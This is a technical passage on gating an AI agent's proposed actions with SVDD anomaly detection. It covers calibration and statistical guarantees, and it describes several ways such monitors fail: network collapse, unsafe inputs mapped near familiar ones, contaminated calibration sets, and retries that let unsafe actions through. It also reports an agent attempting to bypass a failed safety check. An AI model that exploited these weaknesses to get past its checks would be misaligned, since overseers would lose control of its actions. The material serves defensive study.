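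The other two algorithms were neural networks that never trained on anomalies. They predicted what a plant should be producing from its own recent output and the current output of the other plants, and flagged large deviations. They did nearly as well as the best classifiers, though labelled anomalies helped to set their thresholds. For one of them, including the plant's output from the previous hour cut the typical prediction error from around 20% of the plant's capacity to less than 10%. Adding earlier hours helped only slightly. Adding the history of all the other plants did not help at all, though it increased the input for Switzerland's 36 generators from 59 numbers to 899.

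These results are only indirect evidence about SVDD, because the support vector machines were two-class classifiers and the anomalies were false readings, not proposed actions. Still, the support vector machines had access to the same context as the networks and performed poorly, so adding context to the input may not be enough for a method that relies on similarity to past examples. The two predictors suggest that an operator could instead train a model to predict the usual action in the current state, then give SVDD the difference between the proposed action and the prediction. An action that is ordinary in general but wrong in the current state would then be far from the examples.

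### Putting the numbers on a common scale

The gate's distances depend on the units of its inputs. Suppose the third number in each point is the room in the store. With a kernel width of 2, the points (1, 0.5, 2) and (1, 0.5, 1) have a similarity of 0.78. If the operator records the room in a unit ten times larger, the third numbers become 0.2 and 0.1 and the similarity rises to 0.998, so halving the room hardly affects the gate's distances. With a unit ten times smaller, the similarity is practically zero, and small changes in the room outweigh differences in the other numbers.

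The usual solution is to rescale every feature, for instance by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation in the log. The program has to store these values and apply them unchanged to each new action. Rescaling treats all features as equally important, which may not suit a gate. If a harmless feature varies a lot and a dangerous one varies a little, the operator may want to multiply the rescaled dangerous feature by a number above one so that it counts for more.

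Features that never vary across the examples need special handling. Suppose one feature counts the files that an action deletes, and no feasible example deletes any. Its standard deviation is zero, so the program cannot divide by it, and many data-cleaning routines drop such columns. Dropping this one would remove the number that could reveal the agent's first deletion, so the operator should keep it and set its scale by hand.

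Categories raise a similar problem. A common method gives each type of command its own column, with a 1 for the command in use and a 0 for the others. Any two different commands are then √2 apart, so reading a file is no closer to copying it than to deleting it.

### Why distances lose contrast

Commands and web pages are text, so an operator would usually describe them with an embedding, which is a list of numbers produced by a neural network. Similar texts get similar lists. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) reports that common embeddings have between 768 and 3,072 numbers. With so many numbers, the distances between embeddings can become nearly equal.

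The derivation is short. The squared distance between two random points is a sum of m contributions, one for each number in the list. Suppose the contributions are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For large m, the distance then has

mean ≈ √(mμ), standard deviation ≈ σ / (2√μ).

The mean distance between two points grows with m, but the standard deviation stays about the same, so the relative spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. If the numbers follow independent standard bell curves, two points with 2 numbers each are on average 1.8 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.9. With 768 numbers each, the average is 39 and the standard deviation is 1, so nearly all distances lie between 37 and 41.

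This makes the kernel width hard to choose. With a width of 10, two typical examples have a similarity of about 0.0000002, so a new action resembles nothing in the log and the gate rejects almost everything. With a width of 39, nearly all the similarities are between 0.33 and 0.41. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) shows that when distances are this similar, a score that adds up Gaussian similarities reduces to the distance from the average of the examples. SVDD's score is a weighted sum of the same kind, so it reduces to the distance from the weighted average. The gate then behaves like the plain sphere that accepted (1.5, 1.5), which the Gaussian kernel was supposed to improve on.

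Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) found in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that distances can lose contrast with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions, but they also identified data for which this does not happen. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that many high-dimensional data sets vary in only a few underlying ways, which greatly weakens the effect. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) adds that the nearest neighbour can still be the right one after the contrast has almost vanished. The operator can check a log by plotting the distances between its examples. If the distances form one narrow peak, the description needs fewer or better features.

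Choosing better features is difficult without examples of actions the gate should reject. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a distance-based detector on the internal features of image classifiers. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those directions required the unfamiliar images it was meant to detect. Directions that worked for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

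### Learning a smaller description

The operator can let the method learn the features instead of choosing them by hand. *Subspace Support Vector Data Description* (Sohrab, Raitoharju and colleagues, 2018) multiplies each list of D numbers by a matrix Q to get a shorter list of d numbers. The method starts with a random matrix, fits SVDD to the shortened lists, adjusts Q to reduce the weighted variance of the examples, and repeats.

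The method therefore favours directions in which the feasible examples vary little. If the plant's log contains (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 0), the direction with the least variation is the total, which is always 1.5. A gate that checks only the total would reject (1.5, 1.5) but miss any breach of a separate limit on one period.

Sohrab and colleagues compared the method with ordinary SVDD on 14 small data sets. The version without a kernel did much better on some of them, raising F1 from 0.634 to 0.960 on one with 5 features. It raised F1 by only about 0.01 on the two sets with the most features (60 and 64), although a shorter description should help most when there are many features.

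The kernel version's results show how misleading F1 can be for a gate. On two of the data sets, most or all of its variants accepted every test item, which Sohrab and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of C. On one of these sets, measurements of vehicles, accepting everything gave an F1 of 0.858, the highest of any method tested. The target class counted as positive and made up most of the test items, so wrongly accepting the rest lowered F1 only slightly.

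### Deep SVDD and how it collapses

Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, train a network φ with weights W to place the examples close to a fixed centre c. The simpler of their two versions solves

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

where n is the number of examples, Wˡ holds the weights of layer l, and λ sets how strongly the second term discourages large weights. The score of a new action is its squared distance from c after it has passed through the network. The other version also learns a radius and lets a chosen share of the examples lie outside it, as ordinary SVDD does. The finished gate stores only the network, so its size does not grow with the log.

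Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on images, treating one type of image as normal and the other nine as anomalies. On handwritten digits, the simpler version of Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 0.948, against 0.913 for SVDD with a Gaussian kernel. On colour photographs of animals and vehicles, both averaged 0.648. The comparison slightly favoured kernel SVDD, because they chose its kernel width using some labelled test images. Researchers have since applied Deep SVDD to the internal activations of language models.

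The objective has a trivial solution, in which the network maps every input to the centre. Suppose a network has one output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the centre is 1, and the two feasible examples are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). With w₁ = w₂ = 0 and b = 1, the output is 1 for every action, feasible or not, so a gate built on this network accepts everything. The easiest test, checking that the gate accepts held-out feasible examples, won't reveal the problem. The operator can detect it by submitting nonsense actions and seeing that the gate accepts those too.

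Ruff and colleagues prove that three design choices make this collapse possible, and they rule out each one:

- If training can move the centre, it can set all the weights to zero and put the centre wherever the output lands. They start from a network already trained to compress and reconstruct the images, fix the centre at its average output before the Deep SVDD training begins, and make sure the centre differs from the output of a network with zero weights.
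- If a layer has a bias term, a constant such as b above, the network can produce the centre without using its input. They remove all bias terms.
- If a unit's output levels off at a non-zero value, large weights can hold it there and turn it into a constant. They use units without such a limit.

Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) argue in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* that one of these restrictions, leaving out the bias terms, may make the network learn worse features. They keep the bias terms and prevent collapse by changing the training. One variant also trains the network to predict random labels, and the other penalises the network when its outputs for a batch of examples become too similar. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the weaknesses of the original method and criticises the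 method for setting its centre and radius by rules of thumb instead of through the optimisation.

### When the network hides what is unfamiliar

A network can avoid total collapse and still put an unfamiliar action next to familiar ones. If we remove b from the example above, as the restrictions require, the best weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, apart from slight shrinkage from the penalty on large weights. The network sends (3, 0) to 3, far from the centre, so the gate can reject it. But it sends (1, 50) to 1, where the feasible examples are, even though their second number never exceeded 0.1. The first number is 1 in every example, so w₁ acts as the missing bias term. An agent's log can easily contain such a constant, for example a flag that is always on.

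SVDD with a Gaussian kernel on the original numbers would reject (1, 50) at any sensible kernel width, because it always rejects points far enough from the examples. If a network processes the action first, SVDD is guaranteed to reject the action only when the network's output for it is far enough from the outputs for the examples.

The same failure occurs in much larger networks. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the classifier's training task did not require the features that distinguish dogs from cats. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves a more general result for networks trained without labels. If a network keeps only the information that its training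 task requires, it discards everything independent of that task, and no detector that uses its output can recover what is missing. An embedding trained to capture the topic of a web page could therefore lose the difference between reading a police form and submitting it.

One remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances, so that distant inputs cannot end up close together. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, tested this on a detector that had to tell photographs of house numbers from the animals and vehicles in its training data. The AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing, with an unconstrained network and 0.959 with one built to preserve distances. The two networks also differed in architecture, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

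An operator who uses an off-the-shelf embedding usually cannot retrain it in this way. An easier precaution is to set simple limits on the raw inputs as well, such as the number of files an action touches or the amount of money it moves. Such a limit would stop (1, 50) even if the network made it look normal.

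## Setting the threshold and knowing what it guarantees

Fitting SVDD produces a threshold, the radius R, but the operator can choose another without refitting. Raising the threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances.

### Calibrating on safe actions

Suppose the operator holds back 999 feasible examples as a calibration set, fits SVDD to the rest, and sets the threshold at the tenth largest of the 999 calibration distances from the centre. The agent then proposes a new safe action. If this action is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 actions are equally likely, its distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The gate rejects it only if its distance is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%.

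Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use this method to set a threshold for any one-class classifier. It belongs to a family of techniques called conformal prediction. They express the result as a p-value, which for SVDD is

p = (1 + number of calibration examples at least as far from the centre) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. The gate rejects the action if p is at most 0.01. The 1% rate holds whatever the distribution of the data and however poor the fit. But the calibration examples must be ones that SVDD did not use for fitting, because the fit draws the boundary around its own examples and makes them look closer to the centre than new ones.

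The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. As Bates and colleagues point out, an operator has only one, and it may be unlucky. With 999 examples, the true rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, so nine times out of ten it lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% can use the fifth-largest distance instead of the tenth. That enlarges the learned region, which may increase false acceptances.

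An operator who tries several thresholds and keeps the most convenient one needs a bound that holds for all of them at once, such as the one from Bates and colleagues. In their illustration, with 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, the bound raises a p-value from 2.5% to 3.8%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the share of rejected items that are false alarms, also for every threshold at once.

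Unsafe actions that slip into the calibration set usually make the gate too lenient, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports for outlier tests in general. Suppose 5% of the calibration actions are unsafe, and all of them lie farther from the center than any safe action. A threshold that rejects the farthest 2% then falls among the unsafe actions, and the gate accepts three-fifths of similar unsafe actions. The operator would see only a very low rate of false rejections.

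Even a perfectly clean calibration set can't show how often the gate accepts unsafe actions. If the gate scored actions with random numbers instead of distances from the centre, a safe action's score would rank in the top ten out of 1,000 just as often. The gate would still reject exactly 1% of safe actions, but it would also accept 99% of unsafe ones.

Anthropic's tests of a gate in Claude Code, its programming agent, had much more real data for measuring wrongful blocks than for measuring misses. The gate is a classifier, not SVDD. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the gate blocked the agent from retrying with an option that skips the check. According to figures that gu-log (2026) reproduces, the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic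 attempts to leak data. The 0.4% figure is precise to about a tenth of a percentage point, but the 17% figure rests on nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

The same tests show the trade-off between false rejections and missed leaks. The first stage of the gate alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the real calls but missed only 1.8% of the synthetic leaks. The full gate wrongly blocked about one-twentieth as many calls but missed three times as many leaks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has since announced that automated checking of this kind is the default for most subscribers.

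### How errors add up over a task

Because agents take many actions, a small false-rejection rate per action can become a large one per task. If a task needs 50 safe actions, the false-rejection rate is 1% per action, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. At 0.4% per action, it would be 18%.

In practice, false rejections tend to cluster, because an unusual task involves many unusual actions. With the same 1% average, the share of interrupted tasks could be anywhere from 1%, if the gate rejects every action in one task out of a hundred, to 50%, if no task has more than one false rejection. The operator can't work out this share from the per-action rate alone.

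The operator can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole tasks. For each successful run in the calibration set, the program records the largest distance any action reached. With 99 runs, the operator sets the threshold at the fifth largest of these maxima. A new successful run then has a 5% chance of being interrupted, however strongly its actions depend on one another. The operator should also keep each run whole when splitting the log into examples for fitting and for calibration. Otherwise, near-copies from the same run could end up in both sets and make new actions look more familiar than they are.

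Robotics researchers already calibrate this way. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proves the bound and calls the method simple but conservative. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies the method to a two-armed robot. The paper notes that only whole runs need to be exchangeable, not the moments within them, and that worn hardware or a changed environment can still break the guarantee. *SAFE* (2025) describes a threshold that varies during a run, with the same limit on the chance of any false alarm in a successful run. That could suit an agent whose tasks start with routine steps and become more varied. These monitors watch robots rather than approving each action, but the calculation for a gate is the same up to the first alarm.

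Calibrating on maxima raises the threshold, because the largest of 50 distances is usually well above a typical one. The higher threshold interrupts fewer tasks but accepts more unsafe actions. The chance of a false acceptance also grows with repeated attempts. If the gate accepts 5% of unsafe actions and an agent responds to each rejection with another unsafe attempt, the chance that one gets through within ten independent attempts is about 40%.

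### Shrinking the sphere until the unsafe points are outside

An operator who has unsafe examples can use them to set the threshold. Carlevaro and Mongelli (2022), in *A New SVDD Approach to Reliable and Explainable AI*, start with the version of SVDD that uses labelled examples of both classes. They reduce R² slightly, check how many unsafe points are still inside the boundary, and repeat until the share falls below a chosen limit, ideally zero.

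The published procedure reduces R² by 0.01% per step and stops after at most 1,000 steps. Even after 1,000 steps, R² has fallen by only about 10%, so unsafe points may remain inside the boundary. It is simpler to find the unsafe point closest to the center and set the threshold just below its distance.

Shrinking the sphere can exclude many safe actions. The heating plant's gate with a kernel width of 2 wrongly accepts (1.2, 1.2), which scores 0.569 against a threshold of 0.520. To exclude that schedule, the operator has to raise the threshold above 0.569. But the three recorded schedules the gate was trained on all score 0.520, so it then rejects all of them, including the most profitable, (2, 0). It also still accepts (1.1, 1.1), which scores 0.590 and overloads the store.

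Carlevaro and Mongelli propose a second procedure that repeatedly fits a new SVDD to the points inside the current region until few or no unsafe points remain there. Each new fit can change the region's shape as well as its size.

They tested the approach on two problems. The first was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example in dynamical systems. When its equations run backwards in time, the system settles to rest from some starting states and not from others. They simulated 300,000 labelled starting states and fitted SVDD to enclose the stable ones. The fitted region contained no unstable states, even without shrinking. It misclassified about 1.5% of all states, all of them stable states outside the boundary. This is a very favourable case for a gate, because two numbers describe the state completely and the equations contain no noise.

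The second problem was to detect DNS tunnelling, in which an intruder hides data in the look-ups that turn website names into addresses. Here the region encloses the attacks, so the error to eliminate is legitimate traffic inside it. With 3,000 samples for training and 2,000 for testing, shrinking the sphere reduced the share of legitimate samples that fell inside to 1.08%, and refitting reduced it to 0.79%. Legitimate traffic still made up about 20% of the samples inside the region after shrinking and 15% after refitting.

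Carlevaro and Mongelli call their goal "zero statistical error", by which they mean zero error measured on the available data, not certainty. If the test points are used to choose when to stop shrinking the region, zero error on them is little evidence of zero error on new points. In a later doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Methods for eXplainable and Reliable Machine Learning in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Carlevaro describes the guarantees of these early regions as only empirical and presents a probabilistic version.

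### A threshold with a proven bound

That version appeared in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023). It again sets the threshold using unsafe points, but also calculates how many of them may stay inside the boundary and how much data this requires.

The theorem applies to any scalable classifier. This is a classifier with a function f(x, ρ) that accepts x when f is negative, where f rises continuously with the parameter ρ and goes from negative to positive. Raising ρ therefore shrinks the region. For SVDD, with centre a and feature map φ,

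f(x, ρ) = ‖φ(x) − a‖² − (R² − ρ).

Each point x lies on the boundary at exactly one value of ρ, written ρ̄(x), which equals R² minus the squared distance from x to the centre. This value is large for points near the centre because the sphere has to shrink a lot to exclude them.

The operator chooses a risk ε and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, and then takes these steps:

1. Collect n labelled calibration points, both safe and unsafe, drawn independently from the distribution that the guarantee should cover.
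2. Choose a whole number r between 1 and n such that the binomial sum Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, taken from i = 0 to r − 1, is at most δ.
3. Compute ρ̄ for each unsafe calibration point and set ρ to the r-th largest value. At most r − 1 unsafe calibration points then remain inside.
4. If the calibration set has fewer than r unsafe points, accept everything.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting region satisfies

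Pr(the action is unsafe and the gate accepts it) ≤ ε.

The proof compares the chosen region with one whose risk is exactly ε. The number of unsafe calibration points inside that second region follows a binomial distribution with mean εn. The chosen region can be riskier only if the second region happens to contain fewer than r of those points, and the binomial sum in step 2 is the probability of that. Since the operator chose r to keep the sum at or below δ, the guarantee fails with at most that probability. (If safe actions are so common that no region reaches a risk of ε, there is nothing to prove.)

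Carlevaro and colleagues give a simple rule that satisfies step 2. Set r to εn/2, rounded up, and use

n ≥ (7.47/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 2,064 calibration points and r = 52, so up to 51 unsafe points may stay inside the region. The operator could set r to 1 and use only 270 points, but the region would then have to exclude every unsafe calibration point, including any freak case near the centre. With the larger sample, the operator can leave such cases inside.

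The theorem also lets the operator compare kernel widths and other settings. If the operator fits m versions of SVDD and calibrates each on the same data, the probability that any of the guarantees fails is at most mδ. With δ at one in a million, the operator can try nine versions and keep the one that accepts the most safe calibration points, and the probability that its guarantee fails is at most nine in a million.

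### The vehicle-platoon test

Carlevaro and colleagues tested the method on platoons, which are lines of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. They simulated 20,000 runs in which the leading vehicle brakes, varying the number of vehicles, their speeds and distances, the braking force and the quality of the radio link. A run counted as a collision if two neighbouring vehicles came too close, for instance within 2 metres. The classifier had to predict from the starting conditions whether a run would be safe.

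They trained on 3,000 runs and calibrated on 10,320 runs for ε = 0.01, 2,064 for ε = 0.05 and 1,032 for ε = 0.1. For each ε, they tried nine combinations of settings with three classifiers: SVDD, an ordinary support vector machine and logistic regression. The table shows their results for SVDD with a Gaussian kernel.

| Risk ε | Calibration runs | Safe calibration runs accepted | Measured risk | Settings with measured risk above ε |
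|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,320 | 2,395 to 3,548 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 2 of 9 |
| 0.05 | 2,064 | 678 to 889 | 0.05 to 0.06 | 3 of 9 |
| 0.1 | 1,032 | 463 to 529 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 2 of 9 |

The paper doesn't give the number of safe runs in each calibration set, so we can only bound the share that SVDD accepted. At ε = 0.01, the best SVDD region accepted 3,548 safe runs. That is 34% of all calibration runs, so it is at least 34% of the safe ones. Logistic regression accepted up to 5,378 safe runs at the same level, so there were at least that many, and SVDD accepted at most 66% of them. A gate with this region would have rejected between a third and two-thirds of the safe runs.

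The measured risk is harder to reconcile with the theorem. It exceeded ε in 7 of the 27 SVDD entries and in 28 of the 81 entries for all three classifiers. With δ at one in a million, true risks above ε should almost never occur. Some of the excess could be chance in the test data, but that is a weak explanation because the rule for r leaves at most 51 unsafe calibration points inside, so the measured risk should be close to ε/2. In every SVDD entry, it was close to ε or above it.

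Carlevaro and colleagues do not explain the excess. The table may report collisions as a share of accepted runs instead of all runs. At ε = 0.05, accepting 51 unsafe points alongside 678 to 889 safe ones would give a rate of 5% to 7%, near the reported 5% to 6%. The paper's text also describes the bound as conditional on acceptance, although its formula is for the joint probability. But this reading does not fit the logistic-regression results, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. It doesn't refute the proof, but it means the experiment doesn't cleanly confirm it.

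SVDD was not clearly the best of the three classifiers. At ε = 0.05, logistic regression accepted up to 953 safe runs at a measured risk of 0.03, while SVDD accepted 889 at a measured risk of 0.05. The theorem requires labelled unsafe points, and an operator with thousands of them no longer needs a one-class method.

The test is relevant to gating an agent because it used SVDD to judge proposed conditions before anything happened. But the researchers could generate as many collisions as they wanted in the simulator, and no agent was choosing the conditions.

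### What the bound means for a gate

The theorem limits how often an action is both unsafe and accepted, as a share of all proposed actions. An operator is more likely to ask what share of unsafe actions the gate accepts. These can be very different numbers when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals are unsafe, and compare two useless gates:

| | Accepts everything | Tosses a coin |
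|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and accepted, as a share of all proposals | 1% | 0.5% |
| Accepted, as a share of unsafe proposals | 100% | 50% |
| Unsafe, as a share of accepted proposals | 1% | 1% |

The theorem bounds the first row, so the gate that accepts everything already meets ε = 0.01.

The calibration procedure can produce gates nearly as bad as these. With ε = 0.05, about 21 of the 2,064 calibration actions would be unsafe. That is fewer than 52, so the procedure would accept everything. With ε = 0.01, about 103 of the 10,320 calibration actions would be unsafe, and the procedure would leave 51 of them, about half, inside. To guarantee that the gate accepts no more than a tenth of unsafe actions, the operator would need ε = 0.001 and, under the same rule, 103,200 labelled actions.

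Applying the same calculation to unsafe actions alone is more efficient. If all n calibration points are unsafe, the calculation bounds the share of unsafe actions that the gate accepts, and 2,064 points are enough for a 5% bound at δ = 10⁻⁶. The operator must then find 2,064 unsafe actions that are representative of those the agent would propose.

*Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of joint bound from conformal prediction and tests it on 10,000 samples of DNS traffic. The average error stayed below ε for every classifier, but as ε grew, the gap between the error rates for the two classes widened more for SVDD than for the other two classifiers. A gate with a satisfactory average error can therefore still have a high error rate for one class, which may be the unsafe actions.

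A follow-up paper, *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2025), uses a stricter definition. An ε-safe decision region contains only points x at which the probability of being unsafe, given x, is at most ε. Each accepted point has to meet the limit on its own, so accepting everything no longer qualifies just because unsafe actions are rare overall.

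Bayes' rule turns this definition into a test. Let f(x|S) and f(x|U) be the densities of safe and unsafe actions at x, and let p be the share of proposed actions that are safe. Then x belongs to the region if

f(x|S) / f(x|U) ≥ ((1 − ε)/ε) × ((1 − p)/p).

With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the right side is 1, so the gate should accept an action wherever safe actions are at least as dense as unsafe ones. If the agent starts to propose unsafe actions 10% of the time, the right side rises to 11, so the acceptance region has to shrink. The correct threshold depends on how often the agent proposes unsafe actions, which the operator may not know.

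The test depends on the ratio of the two densities, but a one-class method leaves out the density of unsafe actions. SVDD with a Gaussian kernel learns roughly where f(x|S) is high. This gives the same region as the test if unsafe actions are spread evenly over the space, but if they concentrate close to safe ones, as they would when an agent pushes against a limit, a high density of safe actions isn't enough to pass the test.

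For distributions in the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian and the Poisson, Carlevaro and colleagues prove that the boundary is a contour of a single function, and that changing ε or p only changes which contour. They approximate this function with a modified support vector machine trained on both classes. In a simulated test with a target of 5%, the approximations accepted between 0% and 0.9% of unsafe points. But the approximation controls the average error over the region, not the risk at each point, and it assumes that the data are independent draws from one distribution.

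These guarantees hold only for data from the same distribution as the calibration set. The 2023 paper presents this as an advantage, because the operator can fit SVDD to one set of data and calibrate it on another that is closer to actual use. For a gate, that means calibrating on actions proposed by the agent it will check. The operator needs a new calibration set when the agent gets a new model, new tools or new kinds of task.

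### How many unsafe trials a test needs

After setting the threshold, the operator can test the gate on unsafe actions not used for fitting or calibration. If the gate rejects all 300 actions in such a test, the operator can say with 95% confidence that its true false-acceptance rate is at most 1%, because a gate with a 1% rate would reject all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The test doesn't support a stronger claim at that confidence level. In general, n trials without a false acceptance give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. Even if the Claude Code gate had caught all 52 real cases, the bound would have been 5.6%.

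A test that allows a few failures needs more trials. These are the numbers for 95% confidence:

| False acceptances in the test | Trials for a 1% bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

A tighter bound requires proportionally more trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many unsafe actions reach the gate. If a company's agents propose 100,000 actions a day and one in a thousand is unsafe, a gate that misses 1% of the unsafe ones lets through one a day on average.

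The trials must also be independent draws from the unsafe actions the agent would propose, which is the hardest condition to meet. Three hundred rewordings of one forbidden command are closer to a single trial than to 300. A list that engineers wrote from imagination may miss kinds of accident that nobody expected. If the gate fails the test and the operator tightens the threshold in response, the test actions become calibration data, so the next test needs new ones.

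## What to do with a rejected action

A rejected action leaves the agent's task unfinished, so the operator needs a rule for what happens next. The system can stop, ask a person, carry out an action already known to be safe, or change the proposed action until the gate accepts it. The choice depends mainly on whether doing nothing is safe and whether the action consists of numbers.

### Stopping, asking and falling back

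Stopping the agent works when leaving things as they are does no harm. If the gate blocks an agent from submitting a web form, the form isn't sent and nobody is worse off. But in the middle of a job, stopping can be worse than continuing. A drone that receives no commands may crash, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database leaves the records split between two servers.

The operator should also limit how many times the agent can try again after a rejection, since each new proposal is another chance for the gate to accept an action it should reject. The operator can allow one or two more proposals and then end the task.

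Asking a person to review the action suits actions that are rare, not urgent and likely to do serious harm if wrongly decided. It doesn't scale well. If a company's agents propose 100,000 safe actions a day and the gate falsely rejects 1% of them, reviewers receive 1,000 requests. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a day, and reviewers that busy will start approving requests without reading them. Their decisions give the operator new labelled examples, but a single approved action may still fall outside the boundary after the model is refitted.

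Falling back means switching to an action or a simple controller that the operator trusts. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) describes this as common practice in industrial systems, where an inefficient, conservative controller takes over after a warning and runs until the system is well inside its limits again.

Whether a fallback is safe depends on the current state. Even the cautious operator's usual schedule, (0.6, 0.6), overloads the heating plant's store when there is room for only 1 unit. The system should therefore check the fallback in the current state too, and alert a person if it fails the check.

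Switching the plant off cannot overload the hot-water store, but it can leave the house without heat. *Partitioning the Data Domain of Combinatorial Problems for Sequential Optimization* (Hinrichs, Bremer and colleagues, 2016) describes this happening in a simulation of plants that produce heat and electricity together. With a very low target for electricity, the plants stayed off until their hot-water stores ran out. By then the houses needed more heat than the plants could produce, so no feasible schedule remained.

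### Energy agents that exchange support vectors

The closest working precedent for an SVDD gate comes from simulations of power plants. Starting in 2010, Bremer, Rapp and Sonnenschein used SVDD to describe which schedules a small energy unit can run. A software agent controls each unit, and the agents have to choose schedules whose total matches a target, such as the electricity they have sold for the next day. SVDD checks each schedule before the unit runs it, as a gate would. But the agents are ordinary optimisation programs, and every action is a list of numbers.

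A typical plant in these studies produces 1.3 to 4.7 kilowatts of electricity. It also produces heat, which has to go into the house or an 800-litre heat store. After shutting down, the plant must stay off for at least two hours. A schedule gives the average electrical power for each 15-minute interval, so a full-day schedule has 96 numbers.

Each agent builds its model in four steps:

1. It sets a simulator to the state it expects its plant to be in when the schedule starts, including the temperature of the store.
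2. It uses the simulator to collect feasible schedules.
3. It scales the power values to between 0 and 1 and fits SVDD with a Gaussian kernel.
4. It sends the support vectors, their weights and a few facts such as maximum power to whichever program is planning the schedules.

Guessing a full-day schedule at random would almost never produce a feasible one, so the agents build each schedule one interval at a time. They guess a value, check it with the simulator, and start the next interval from the resulting state. *Support Vector Decoder for Constraint-Handling in Distributed Real Power Planning* (Bremer, 2013) gives an example in which a third of the possible values in each interval are infeasible. If the agents can guess up to four times per interval, the chance of completing all 96 intervals in the day is (1 − (1/3)⁴)⁹⁶, about 30%.

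After the fourth step, the planning program can check a schedule without running the simulator or being given the plant's constraints. It can treat a heating plant and a refrigerator the same way, because it has received a set of support vectors from each.

Checking schedules was not enough for planning, because the program has to search through combinations of schedules for many plants, and nearly all the combinations it tries contain an infeasible schedule. The search can add a penalty that grows with a schedule's distance outside the learned region. Bremer reports that searches with such penalties mostly got stuck on infeasible schedules, because every plant added another penalty. He and Sonnenschein therefore developed a decoder, a procedure that turns any schedule into one inside the learned region.

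### How the decoder repairs a schedule

In *A Distributed Greedy Algorithm for Constraint-based Scheduling of Energy Resources* (2012), Bremer and Sonnenschein used the decoder in a method where agents take turns choosing schedules for their plants. Each agent subtracts the other plants' total planned output from the target to get the schedule that would hit the target exactly. Its own plant usually can't run that schedule, so the agent uses the decoder to turn it into one the plant can run, then updates the total and passes it on.

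*Constraint-handling for Optimization with Support Vector Surrogate Models* (Bremer and Sonnenschein, 2013) gives a fuller account. Let z be the rejected schedule and v₁ to vₘ the support vectors. The decoder works in three steps.

To map the schedule into the feature space, the decoder computes the similarity of z to every support vector and multiplies the list of similarities by G^(−1/2), where G is the table of similarities between the support vectors. The result is a point y with m coordinates.

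**Move the point to the sphere.** Let a be the centre of the sphere, R its radius and D the distance of z from the centre. The decoder replaces y with

y′ = a + (R/D)(y − a).

Since z was rejected, its distance D from the centre is greater than the radius R, so the formula moves it straight towards the centre. A variant of the formula moves it further inside the sphere.

**Find a schedule that matches the new point.** Usually no schedule corresponds exactly to y′, so the decoder looks for one that comes close. It writes y′ as a combination of the support vectors with weights w₁ to wₘ, starts from z and repeatedly applies

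z ← Σ wᵢ K(vᵢ, z) vᵢ / Σ wᵢ K(vᵢ, z)

until z stops changing.

The gate can accept a replacement action that is still unsafe. This happens with the heating plant's gate when it has three examples and a kernel width of 2. The gate rejects (1.5, 1.5) because D is 0.742, which exceeds R, at 0.693. After the second step, the weights are −0.011 for (0, 0) and 0.474 for each of the other two schedules. The third step then settles at about (1.01, 1.01). The gate accepts this schedule easily, with a score of 0.605 against a threshold of 0.520, but the schedule's total of 2.02 still slightly overloads the store.

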